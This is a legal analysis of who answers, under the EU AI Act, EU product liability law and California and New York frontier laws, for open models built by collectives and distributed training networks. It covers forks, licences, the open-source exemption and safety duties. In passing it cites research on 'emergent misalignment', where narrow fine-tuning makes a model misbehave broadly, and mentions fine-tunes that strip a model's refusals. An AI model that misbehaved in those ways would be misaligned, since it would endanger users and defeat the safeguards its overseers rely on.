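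OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes a consortium of 20 members, coordinated by Jan Hajič of Charles University and co-led by AMD Silo AI, a company. If AMD's engineers made the decisions about training and release while the university handled the grant, the company would be a serious candidate for the party that answers for the model. The project's description doesn't suggest this, and co-leadership alone probably wouldn't make the company answerable in place of the named coordinator.

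If the consortium itself were the provider, someone would have to establish who belongs to it. The EU's funding page lists 19 organisations, including the coordinator, but omits the University of Helsinki, which appears in the partner list that the ELLIS Institute Tübingen published at the start of the project. The reason may be administrative, such as a partner taking part without receiving the grant directly, but a regulator would need to know it.

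OpenEuroLLM is still in a much better position than BigScience. According to Cornelißen, the model card comes with the training-data summary that the AI Act requires, so the consortium is evidently acting as if the Act applied. OpenEuroLLM's schedule in *OELLM's Deliverables* ends in January 2028 with the final models and a training report that is meant to cover regulatory compliance. The consortium may well dissolve after that, but Charles University, which has existed since 1348, will presumably remain.

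### Networks open to outside hardware

The AI Act makes it fairly clear who is responsible for the well-known models that networks have trained on strangers' machines, even though it may seem that nobody is.

The people who supplied the GPUs for Covenant-72B in a sense developed the model, but they did so for Covenant AI, which ran the project and released the model under the Covenant name. Section 3.1.1 covers this arrangement. An actor that has another actor develop a model for it, and then places that model on the market, is the provider. Like contractors, the contributors were paid, though in tokens.

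Responsibility under the Act depends on who developed the model, or had it developed, and who released it under their name. Covenant AI and Bittensor's co-founder do not seem to disagree on those points, so their dispute over who really controlled the network matters less here, although control over the payments could decide who was able to stop the run.

Psyche, a network from the company Nous Research, has a component called the coordinator, a program on the Solana blockchain that records who is taking part and starts each round of training. A program is neither a person nor a body, so the coordinator cannot be a provider. A regulator would instead have to look to whoever set up the run and released the model, which would normally be Nous Research.

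The case is harder if a participant publishes the model first. Everyone in Covenant's network held a full copy of the weights during training, so any of them could have uploaded an unfinished version under their own name. That participant would have helped develop the model and placed it on the market, while the organiser would have developed it without releasing it. The participant would probably be the provider of the leaked version, although the definition was hardly written with this case in mind. The problem cannot arise in the same way in a network like Agora, where each contributor holds only one section of the model.

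It is also unclear what would happen if there were no company at all, just public code, a blockchain contract and anonymous participants who vote. The Commission could then pursue only "the collaborative". American courts have already dealt with roughly similar organisations, though in finance.

### When is a group a "person"?

California's frontier law, passed in 2025, does not define "person", so ten institutions that train a model together might each stay below the compute threshold. SB 1047, the broader AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have closed this gap by defining "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase the 2025 law lacks.

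A lawyer for the ten institutions would stress that legislators had suitable words available and left them out. The state could answer that "person" in a statute ordinarily includes associations. California's unfair-competition law, part of the same code, expressly covers "associations and other organizations of persons". The state's argument seems stronger, because the opposite reading would give developers a reason not to incorporate. But an association needs some common purpose and organisation. Ten universities that signed a joint research agreement would probably qualify, while strangers who each fine-tuned the same public model would not.

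Federal law has a clearer default. The Dictionary Act, which supplies standard meanings for words in acts of Congress, defines "person" to include associations, partnerships and societies unless the context indicates otherwise. That definition would apply to a federal frontier AI law that did not define "person" itself.

If the law treats the group as a person, its members' personal liability depends mostly on whether the group operates for profit. In California, as in most states, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they didn't mean to, and each partner is personally liable for all its debts. Members of a nonprofit association are not liable merely because they belong to it, but they are liable for harm they personally cause and for contracts they personally guarantee.

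Two cases in California's federal courts, neither involving AI, show how this works for people who cooperate mainly through software. Both concern a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs a blockchain project through votes by holders of a digital token, usually without incorporating.

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading platform. The judge allowed the regulator to sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. In June 2023 he held that it was a "person" under the federal commodities statute and imposed a penalty of about $640,000. This was a default judgment because nobody appeared for the DAO, so no defendant contested the reasoning. In a separate settlement with the founders, the regulator treated everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member who could be personally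 liable. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from taking part in governance.

The other case involved Lido DAO, which pools cryptocurrency to earn rewards. An investor who had lost money on Lido's token sued, and in November 2024 the judge ruled that the investor had plausibly described a general partnership. Three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, had to stay in the case as alleged partners. The judge dismissed a fourth firm because the complaint didn't show that it had taken a meaningful part in running Lido. This early ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, not who would pay.

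The comparison should reassure BigScience's volunteers, who weren't running a business and had no share in any profits. It is more worrying for some people in a token-funded training network. Someone who rents out GPUs and is paid for each accepted contribution looks like a contractor, but someone who holds a large stake, votes on the network's rules and gains when the token rises looks a lot like the firms in the Lido case. Mersinger's objection has some force here, because the safest course for such a person is to stop voting, and a network supervises its training less well when its members don't vote.

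In Europe, national law determines who answers for a model that no single company built. Under German law, for example, anyone who signs a contract in the name of an association without legal personality is personally liable under that contract. A collective therefore has good reason to have a university or foundation sign its contracts for computing time.

Public fines are less certain. EU competition law has a procedure for collecting a fine from the members when a trade association cannot pay it. The AI Act's article on fines for model providers has no such procedure. If the Commission fined a collaborative that had no assets, it might collect nothing, which may be one reason it prefers to hold the coordinator responsible.

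### When a fork gets its own provider

A fork is an altered version of a project that someone develops separately from the original. The AI Act's preamble mentions that people may modify a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when that happens. Under section 3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one third.

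A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the change. The documentation covers what the modifier did, and the copyright policy and data summary cover only the data the modifier used. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

INTELLECT-2, which the company Prime Intellect released in 2025, shows how lenient the test is. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba, and trained it further. Outside contributors' machines produced answers to problems, and training nodes used those answers to update the weights. This additional training almost certainly used far less than a third of the original compute, so under the rule of thumb Prime Intellect would not be the provider, even though it released the model under its own brand.

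The one-third test applies only to outsiders, who are easy to identify when a company built the model but harder to identify when a community did. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that anything the original provider does to its own model counts as work on the same model, however much computing it takes. Suppose a former BigScience volunteer trains BLOOM for another 200 billion tokens, well past the one-third mark of about 122 billion. If Hugging Face is BLOOM's provider, the volunteer is an outsider and becomes the provider of the new version. If BigScience is the provider, the volunteer could claim to be continuing the group's work, which would make BigScience responsible for the new version even though the workshop closed in 2022.

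The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may help decide who made a modification. This is useful when a customer fine-tunes a model on a company's servers, but not when the weights are open, because anyone can get a copy.

Almost all forks stay below the one-third mark, so they have no provider of their own. The original provider is responsible for the original model. If no provider could be found for BLOOM, nobody would have a provider's duties for BLOOM or most of its forks.

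Many people doubt that compute is the right thing to measure. Hacker and Holweg point to research on "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model misbehave much more widely. They would keep the one-third test but add a structured risk assessment, so that a modifier whose change creates a major risk would become a provider even after a tiny training run. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, also reports cases in which fine-tuning open-weight models on modest datasets quickly and materially changed their capabilities.

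The risk this objection raises is real. As a rule for forks, however, the proposal relies on people who modify a model to assess their own work honestly. A bank adapting a model for its customers might do so, but an anonymous hobbyist who deliberately removes a model's refusals already knows what could go wrong and probably won't report it to EU regulators.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses measuring changes in behaviour directly. An evaluator could compare the capability profiles of the original and modified models, or their answers to individual questions. Someone other than the modifier can do this when the weights are public, so it suits open models better. The expense would still limit it to the few forks that many people use.

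The final guidelines also dropped a safeguard for modifiers. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's draft would have made a modifier a provider if the original compute and the modification together first crossed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk. Apertus-70B, for example, took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One group could train it further with 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third of the original, and a second group could do the same to the result. The total would then be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither group would have passed the one-third threshold. Each would need to train on nearly five trillion tokens, so nobody will do this by accident. But two publicly funded projects that build on each other's work could cross the systemic-risk threshold this way without trying to evade the rules.

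### Liability for harm

The AI Act's provider rules determine who deals with the regulator. They don't decide who compensates an injured person, and the guidelines expressly exclude liability law. The main EU law on compensation is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Prelude 9B came out six days too early to be covered, but the chat version that OpenEuroLLM has promised within weeks may well be.

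The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone.

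Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Under the preamble, which goes further than anything in the AI Act, contributing to such software or putting it in an open repository does not count as making it available on the market unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's example of a repository upload under the AI Act has no such exception for non-commercial activity, so the same upload could make a research collective a provider with regulatory duties under the Act but not a manufacturer liable for damages under the directive.

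The preamble treats supply by a nonprofit as "in principle" not business-related unless it takes place in the course of a commercial activity, which leaves the nonprofit to work out whether its activity is commercial. Under another passage, products made for a publicly financed service count as commercial even when they are free. EleutherAI has a good case for being outside the directive when it gives away a research model. OpenEuroLLM's case is weaker because its consortium includes companies and Charles University, in its announcement, promised models for "commercial, industrial and public services".

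Whether a file of weights counts as a product is also unsettled. The directive excludes "mere source code", and weights are similar in that they do nothing until someone runs them. But they are much closer to a working component, which the directive covers, than to text that a programmer reads. A court would probably treat them as software, particularly if a company supplied them for use in other products.

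Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer must be a "natural or legal person". The AI Act's definition of a provider also includes any "other body", so an unincorporated workshop can't be a manufacturer even if it counts as a provider. An injured person would have to find a member with legal personality who developed the model or put its name on it. If the release was commercial, a disclaimer in the licence would not block the claim, because EU law does not let manufacturers limit or exclude liability towards injured people by contract. This applies even to licences such as Apache 2.0, which disclaims nearly all liability.

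When a business builds a noncommercial open model into a product, the business is liable for the model's defects and the original developers are not. This is probably the most important protection volunteers have. It also means an injured person can sue someone who has money.

Forks are more complicated because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as a manufacturer. If no product-safety rule sets another threshold, a change is substantial when it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a hazard. The definition does not depend on computing power, so a start-up that uses an afternoon of fine-tuning to remove an open model's refusals and then sells access could be liable for injuries without being a provider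 under the AI Act.

Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer and vice versa. This would be simpler, and it makes sense under their own risk-based test. But if courts used the Commission's one-third threshold instead, the start-up would escape both laws.

The hosting site has a limited role. If no responsible business in the EU can be identified, an injured person may ask a distributor to identify whoever made or supplied the product, and a distributor that fails to answer within a month becomes liable. Whether a free model repository is a distributor again depends on whether its activity is commercial. If the responsible parties have ceased to exist, member states are allowed, but not required, to compensate victims through public schemes.

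Someone harmed by a volunteer-built model that the directive doesn't cover must rely on national law and will usually have to prove negligence. That is difficult when hundreds of people worked on the model and the harmful behaviour can't easily be traced to any of them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

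## What does the EU's open-source exemption remove, and what remains?

The AI Act's open-source exemption frees a qualifying project from two documentation duties and from having to appoint an EU representative. The project still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. To qualify, it must use a free and open-source licence, publish certain information and charge nothing for access to the model. BLOOM probably fails the licence condition because its licence forbids a list of harmful uses. If so, whoever is responsible for BLOOM has more paperwork because of a restriction that BigScience adopted for safety.

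### The duties that fall away

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, exempts providers of open models from preparing the technical documentation that authorities can request and the information for companies that build the model into a product. Article 54(6) exempts those based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. This second exemption helps EleutherAI and Ai2, which are American, and the Swiss AI Initiative, but not OpenEuroLLM, whose coordinator is in Prague.

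*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical documentation form that comes with the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for model providers. The form covers the training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Providers who follow the code keep the form current and store it for ten years after release. An exemption from this duty would be a real help to a workshop that lasted 14 months.

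The waiver of information for downstream companies saves less work, because a project qualifies only if it publishes the model's weights, its architecture and information on its usage. The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and its limitations. It should also include the instructions and tools needed to build the model into a system. The waived documents would have contained most of this anyway.

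A project doesn't have to publish its training data or code to qualify. Ai2 publishes both for its OLMo models and gets the same relief as a company that uploads only weights and a short description under Apache 2.0. The Act keeps the copyright policy and the training-data summary because, according to *Recital 104* in its preamble, an open licence may reveal little about the training data or about compliance with copyright law. Open providers must also cooperate with the European Commission when it investigates.

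The exemption ends if a model carries systemic risk. All the waived duties then apply, along with the heavier ones for such models. A project that crosses the compute threshold can anticipate this. Designation by the Commission after release would be harder to handle, because the project would have to document training and tests that it had never needed to write up, perhaps after the people who ran them had left.

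### The copyright policy

EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), unless the rights holder has opted out. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law and, in particular, for finding and respecting those opt-outs.

The Act doesn't prescribe a format for the copyright policy, but the Code of Practice offers one. As Osborne and colleagues summarise it, a provider puts the policy in a single document and assigns people to carry it out. Its web crawlers stay out of paywalled content and sites on official piracy lists. They also obey robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers may collect from a website, and other machine-readable opt-outs. The provider takes technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training material, and names a contact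 for complaints.

It is less clear which opt-outs count besides robots.txt. The European Commission began consulting on this in December 2025, according to a notice from the Society for Computers and Law, *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

The code is mainly about crawling, whereas many community-governed projects train on datasets that someone else crawled. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the third draft for this focus, which the final code kept. A project can therefore follow the code without checking whether the makers of its dataset respected opt-outs, but a rights holder could still sue the project under copyright law. The Swiss AI Initiative reduced this risk for Apertus by applying later opt-outs to older crawls.

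Universities and research nonprofits may also be able to rely on a separate exception that lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, which rights holders can't opt out of. In 2024 a Hamburg court accepted that this exception covered LAION, a German nonprofit, when it downloaded images to assemble a dataset. The ruling didn't address training a model on the dataset and giving the model to businesses, so a project would be unwise to base its whole policy on the ruling.

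Signing the code is optional, and a project can sign the copyright chapter alone. The Commission expects providers who don't sign to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing those measures with the code. It warns that these providers may receive more requests for information. A small project with no legal staff may find it easier to sign, if it has someone who can sign on its behalf.

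### The training summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes a form that every provider must complete and publish. The form identifies the provider and the model, gives the amount of training data in broad ranges, and lists the sources. The provider also describes how it processed the data, including what it did about copyright and illegal content. The summary covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning.

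For material that the provider scraped from the web, or had someone scrape for it, the provider must name the crawlers, give the dates and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized enterprises can list the top 5% or the top 1,000. EleutherAI is probably small enough to do this. Charles University, which coordinates OpenEuroLLM, has thousands of employees, far above the EU's usual limit of 249 for these enterprises, so OpenEuroLLM's summary may have to be longer.

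To protect trade secrets, the Commission asks for less detail about licensed and private datasets than about public ones. A project that trains only on public data therefore has to disclose more than a company that buys licences from publishers. This adds little work if the project has already named its datasets. Synthetic data may take more work, because the provider has to name the models that generated it, and volunteers who contribute post-training examples do not always record where the examples came from.

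Providers do not have to list individual works in the training data summary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, may check whether a provider has completed the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book was in the training data. If a rights holder asks about a domain the summary doesn't list, the Commission recommends that the provider answer but doesn't require it. According to Osborne and colleagues, a provider who trains a released model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially.

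### A free licence and no monetisation

The exemption applies only if the licence lets everyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission says a licence doesn't qualify if, for example, it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans sharing the model, or requires services with many users to get an extra licence. A licence may still require users to credit the project and to release modified versions on the same or similar terms. Osborne and colleagues classify OLMo 2 as qualifying, but not Meta's Llama 3-8B.

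The ban on monetisation comes from the preamble rather than Article 53(2), which does not mention money. The European Commission's *Recital 103* excludes models that a provider offers for a price or has "otherwise monetised", including through technical support or other services. Read literally, this would exclude a nonprofit that sells any support for its model. The April 2025 draft of the guidelines, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, came close to that reading. The final version is more lenient, counting a paid service against a provider only if people need it to get or use the model.

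Suppose a nonprofit uploads its weights to the Hugging Face Hub under Apache 2.0 and also sells hosted access to people without GPUs. Under the final guidelines it keeps the exemption, because the weights remain free. It would lose the exemption if the model were available only on its own site and that site charged for access or carried paid advertising. It can also sell optional training and support, as well as extra tools and premium features if the free model works without them.

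A dual-licensed model doesn't qualify for the exemption if academics use it for free while businesses pay. Another form of dual licensing, common in ordinary software, is harder to judge. Anyone, including a business, may use the program for free if they share their changes on the same terms, and those who want to keep their changes private must buy a separate licence. A model licensed this way arguably qualifies, because commercial use doesn't require payment and the Commission lets licences require that changes be shared on the same terms.

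Grants and donated computing shouldn't affect the exemption, since the donor isn't paying for access. The guidelines don't address training networks like Covenant's, whose backers may profit from a token even though the model is free. The guidelines disregard sales by a microenterprise, which has fewer than ten staff, only when the customer is also one.

A nonprofit that regularly sells services looks more like it is acting in a business-related context, which is the test for whether the Act covers its model at all. Offering a hosting service could therefore leave the open-source exemption intact but defeat the nonprofit's argument that the Act doesn't cover its model in the first place.

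The condition on personal data is easier to overlook. The Commission treats requiring users to hand over personal data as monetisation unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing from it. Some projects make users accept the licence through a form before downloading, and on the Hub such a form normally gives the project the user's name and email address. The guidelines allow user verification as a safety measure, but recording who has accepted a licence is not quite the same thing. A project that wants such a form should collect as little data as possible and use it for nothing else.

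### Two responsible-use licences against the guidelines

BigScience and BigCode each wrote a responsible-use licence that allows commercial use. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must pass on the licence's use restrictions. The BigScience (2022) licence has 13 restrictions. BigCode's later licence has 14, many reworded to depend on the user's intent.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent about such terms. Paragraph 80 allows no restrictions on use except those that ensure credit and distribution on similar terms. Paragraph 84 says that a licence must "generally permit use for any purpose" but may include specific, safety-oriented limits. These have to concern applications or domains that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. They must also be proportionate and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.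 The April draft contained only the strict rule. Since the Commission added the safety passage later, the sensible reading is that paragraph 84 is an exception to paragraph 80. On that reading, the main clauses come out roughly as follows:

| Restricted use | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting or harming minors | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Malware | No specific clause | Probably passes |
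| Medicine | All medical advice and interpretation of results: doubtful | Only advice meant to replace a professional's: probably passes |
| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | Producing information for use in these fields: doubtful | Fully automated decisions only: probably passes |
| Personal information | Anything that could be used to harm someone: doubtful | Only with the purpose of harming: probably passes |
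| Text not labelled as machine-generated | Any context: doubtful | Public contexts: a close call |
| Disparaging others | Doubtful | Only if intentional: still doubtful |
| Breaking any applicable law | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The clauses that pass are narrow and concern serious harm. Both licences also forbid exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, in wording close to a ban in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so the Commission could hardly call that clause disproportionate.

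BigScience's clause on justice and asylum shows how a restriction can go too far. It is aimed at uses such as predicting who will commit a crime, but it forbids generating information for use in asylum processes. On its face, that covers a charity that uses BLOOM to translate an applicant's statement, an obvious use for a multilingual model. BigCode's version bans only fully automated decision-making in these fields, so it would allow the charity's translation. Similarly, BigScience's medical clause would stop a hospital from testing a tool that drafts advice for a doctor to check.

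In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that BigScience opened on the Hub, a researcher in linguistic steganography objected that the labelling clause affected the whole field. Steganographers hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and a label saying that a machine wrote the text would defeat the purpose. BigCode limited its own clause to public contexts, which is an improvement, but unlabelled text does not always pose a significant risk.

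The ban on disparagement is doubtful even if it covers only intentional disparagement, because satire and harsh reviews are intentional too. The clause on breaking the law doesn't meet paragraph 84's requirement to be specific, even though people have to obey the law anyway. It covers every law everywhere, so a journalist who used the model to write an illegal criticism of an authoritarian government would breach the licence.

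Terms outside the lists of forbidden uses also cause trouble. BigScience requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. This restricts anyone who prefers an older version, and it has nothing to do with a dangerous application or domain. BigCode dropped that requirement but kept a right to restrict use remotely when someone breaks the licence. BigCode says in its FAQ that the model has no mechanism for this, so the right matters only when people use the model through a hosted service. BigCode also requires anyone who shares a modified version to document it at least as well as the original. That is good safety practice, but a strict reader could object because the term neither requires credit nor limits dangerous use.

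A single unacceptable restriction disqualifies a licence. BigScience's licence has several doubtful restrictions and probably fails. BigCode's has a reasonable chance of qualifying, though its clauses on disparagement and breaking the law could still disqualify it. Whether it qualifies matters in practice for StarCoder2-15B, BigCode's 2024 model, which was released under that licence and trained with roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP of compute.

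If BigScience had released the same weights under Apache 2.0, with no restrictions on harmful use, the model would have met the licence condition. A project that takes an extra precaution can therefore have more duties than one that takes none. The Code of Practice avoids a smaller version of this problem with copyright. It calls for most providers to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, but lets open-source providers warn users in the documentation instead. A project could also warn against other harmful uses rather than prohibit them, although a warning in a model card isn't binding.

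### The case for a narrow reading

On a narrow reading of the exemption, no licence that restricts use qualifies, whatever the reason. This reading fits the usual meaning of "open source". BigCode concedes that its licence is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, the standard one for software, because it restricts use. Osborne and colleagues also read the guidelines as excluding licences with acceptable-use restrictions, apart from the safety exception. One of them, Yacine Jernite, co-wrote the BigCode licence, so this reading does not come from opponents of such licences. EU courts also tend to interpret exceptions strictly.

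A narrow rule is also easier to apply. A company's lawyer can recognise Apache 2.0 immediately but has to guess whether a chatbot that mocks a politician "disparages" him. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell argues that developers who choose this type of licence want a compromise between complete control over the forbidden uses and the legal comfort of a permissive licence, and he asks where that compromise lies. He also notes that lawyers cost money and can recover only what the person who broke the terms has. For BLOOM it isn't even obvious who would sue, since the licensor is a group of participants in a workshop that has closed.

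The narrow reading fits poorly with the exemption's purpose. The exemption removes transparency duties because people can already inspect a published model. Forbidding malware doesn't make a model less transparent, so it is odd for the ban to bring those duties back. The Act's wording also leaves some room for a broader reading. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) quotes the preamble, which calls a licence free and open-source "also when" it requires credit and similar terms. The word "also" suggests that other conditions might be acceptable.

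The transparency argument is convincing for a licence with a short list of precise bans. It is weaker for a licence like BigScience's, whose vague restrictions discourage reuse, because the preamble also justifies the exemption by the research and innovation that free reuse makes possible. The Commission's compromise in paragraph 84 is therefore about right, although the EU's Court of Justice could still prefer the narrow reading.

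A permissive licence is the safest choice for a new project. A project that wants binding restrictions should keep them few and specific, and it could prepare the waived documentation in case its licence doesn't qualify for the exemption. BigScience's participants published enough about BLOOM to complete much of that documentation, but somebody would still have to keep it up to date.

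## Which duties can a distributed project not carry out as written?

At least some community-governed projects cannot carry out three of the duties as written. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. A training network that gives every participant a full copy of the model cannot keep unreleased weights on devices it controls. A disbanded project cannot keep assessing its model's risks unless someone takes over. The other duties are feasible, although several are expensive or require a project to give one person or committee more authority than its members may like.

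Most of the demanding duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to fulfil those duties.

The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years.

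| Duty | Who has it | For a distributed project |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers (California, New York) | Easy |
| Safety framework | Providers of systemic-risk models (EU), large frontier developers (both states) | Feasible if someone can stop a release |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Mainly providers of systemic-risk models | Expensive |
| Security of unreleased weights | Mainly providers of systemic-risk models | Expensive for a consortium, impossible for some training networks |
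| Incident reporting | Providers of systemic-risk models, all frontier developers | Feasible, but the project will hear of few incidents |
| Recall | Any model provider, if the European Commission orders it | Impossible after download |
| Lifelong risk assessment | Providers of systemic-risk models | Impossible after disbanding, unless there is a successor |
| Whistleblower protection | Frontier developers (California), organisations in general (EU) | Easy to obey, but California's rule leaves out volunteers |

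### The transparency report

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists what California's basic transparency report must contain: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A model card, the descriptive page that open developers normally publish beside the weights, is enough to meet this requirement. New York's list is the same, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

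BLOOM is far too small for either law to cover, but its 2022 model card already contains almost all of this information, including an email address for questions. A volunteer could write such a report in an afternoon. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Producing that summary is no easier than doing the assessments.

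Both states also forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In a project with hundreds of members, a volunteer's stray forum post is probably not a statement by the developer, and California excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### A safety framework and someone to decide

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a safety framework defines tiers of risk, the precautions each tier would require, when the provider tests the model during training, and who is responsible for each part of the process. The provider must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before release. The provider also gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework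 at least every 12 months.

The code assumes that the provider has a management board. A committee of the board or an independent council oversees the risks, particular executives are responsible for managing them, and someone outside the core business monitors how they do it. Under California's looser law, a large frontier developer has to describe its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it doesn't have to name anyone.

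BigScience would have struggled with the code's version of this duty. Its thirty working groups decided by consensus and had no executive, and consensus works badly for deciding whether to cancel a release that hundreds of people have spent a year on. Still, the code accepts councils and boards as overseers, so a steering committee could take on that role. BigCode's committee could probably have done so by passing a resolution.

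It is harder to keep the person who monitors the risks separate from the people who build the model, because in a core team of five that person is likely to be one of the builders. A university in the consortium could lend someone from its research-ethics or security staff, though that person may know little about language models.

The framework document takes little work to write. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, offers a free template matched to the code's requirements. A project should copy it with care, because California requires large frontier developers to comply with whatever framework they publish, and a template that suits a well-staffed company can commit volunteers to work they will never do.

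A framework cannot give a project control that the project's design rules out. In a network like Covenant's, any participant could publish the model even if a committee had voted against publishing it.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Under the code, a provider runs lighter tests at set points during training and a full risk assessment before release. The two state laws require large frontier developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and then publish summaries of what they did, but don't prescribe any tests.

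Computing power is a small part of what testing a model requires. Putting 10,000 test questions to a 70-billion-parameter model, at 2,000 tokens per question-and-answer pair and two operations per parameter for each token, takes about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the compute used to train Apertus-70B.

People are the expensive part of testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. A developer needs biologists who can write and judge the questions, and perhaps a trial that compares novices with and without the model. An open developer also has to test a version fine-tuned to remove the model's refusals, since anyone with the weights can make one. Testing only the released version would miss what the model can do for someone who wants to misuse it.

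Even so, the cost should be tolerable for a project large enough to have the duty. At an illustrative $2 per H100 hour, reaching 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $11 million, so a $500,000 testing programme would add less than 5%. But a community-governed project often has its computing donated, and it can't use a grant of supercomputer time to pay a biologist for testing.

The code's preamble offers some relief by encouraging providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, allowing simpler compliance for small companies and not requiring providers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. If somebody else has already tested a closely similar model, a project could rely partly on that work. Providers normally need independent evaluators as well, but they may go ahead without them if they search early and in good faith and find nobody qualified. Testing is still expensive, and some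 projects could not afford it without cash funding, but distributed governance does not make it impossible.

### Securing weights before release

According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, providers who follow the code state which attackers they want to keep out and choose security measures to match, including measures against insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that for unreleased weights, providers must keep a registry of every device and location where the weights are stored, prevent copying to unmanaged devices, restrict access to the places that house the hardware, and inspect those places.

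A network like Covenant's cannot do this, because every participant keeps a full copy of the weights on an unmanaged device. Encryption doesn't solve the problem, because participants have to decrypt the weights to train them. Agora's split model does better, although its organiser still has to protect the saved checkpoints.

A consortium can comply, with some inconvenience, by keeping the weights at one supercomputing centre until release and letting the other members test the model through an interface. But members often join a research consortium because they want to work on the weights directly.

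A project has reason to guard a model even if it intends to give it away. The final safety tests come shortly before release, and their results might lead the project to change its plan. If the model leaks first, the project loses that choice. The leak may also put into circulation an unfinished version that has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

The code already deals with much of this problem. The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Companies have released the weights of models far stronger than anything a community-governed project has trained, so nearly every such project would qualify today. The exemption is in the code but not in Article 55, so a project that relies on it depends on the Commission continuing to accept the code as adequate.

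California and New York require a large frontier developer only to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights. Neither law sets a minimum standard for that security. A training network could arguably comply with the letter of both laws by truthfully stating that every participant has a copy of the weights.

### Reporting incidents without seeing use

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. Both states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for serious disruption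 of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious injury.

These rules suit a company that runs its model on its own servers and can search its logs. The developer of an open model sees only a download count and whatever people choose to mention. Every deadline starts when the developer learns of a problem, so a developer who learns of almost none can still comply.

California's definition of a critical safety incident also loses much of its content once the weights are public. AGORA's text lists four kinds of incident:

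- Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, when it results in death or injury. After an open release hardly any access is unauthorised.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. This still applies in full.
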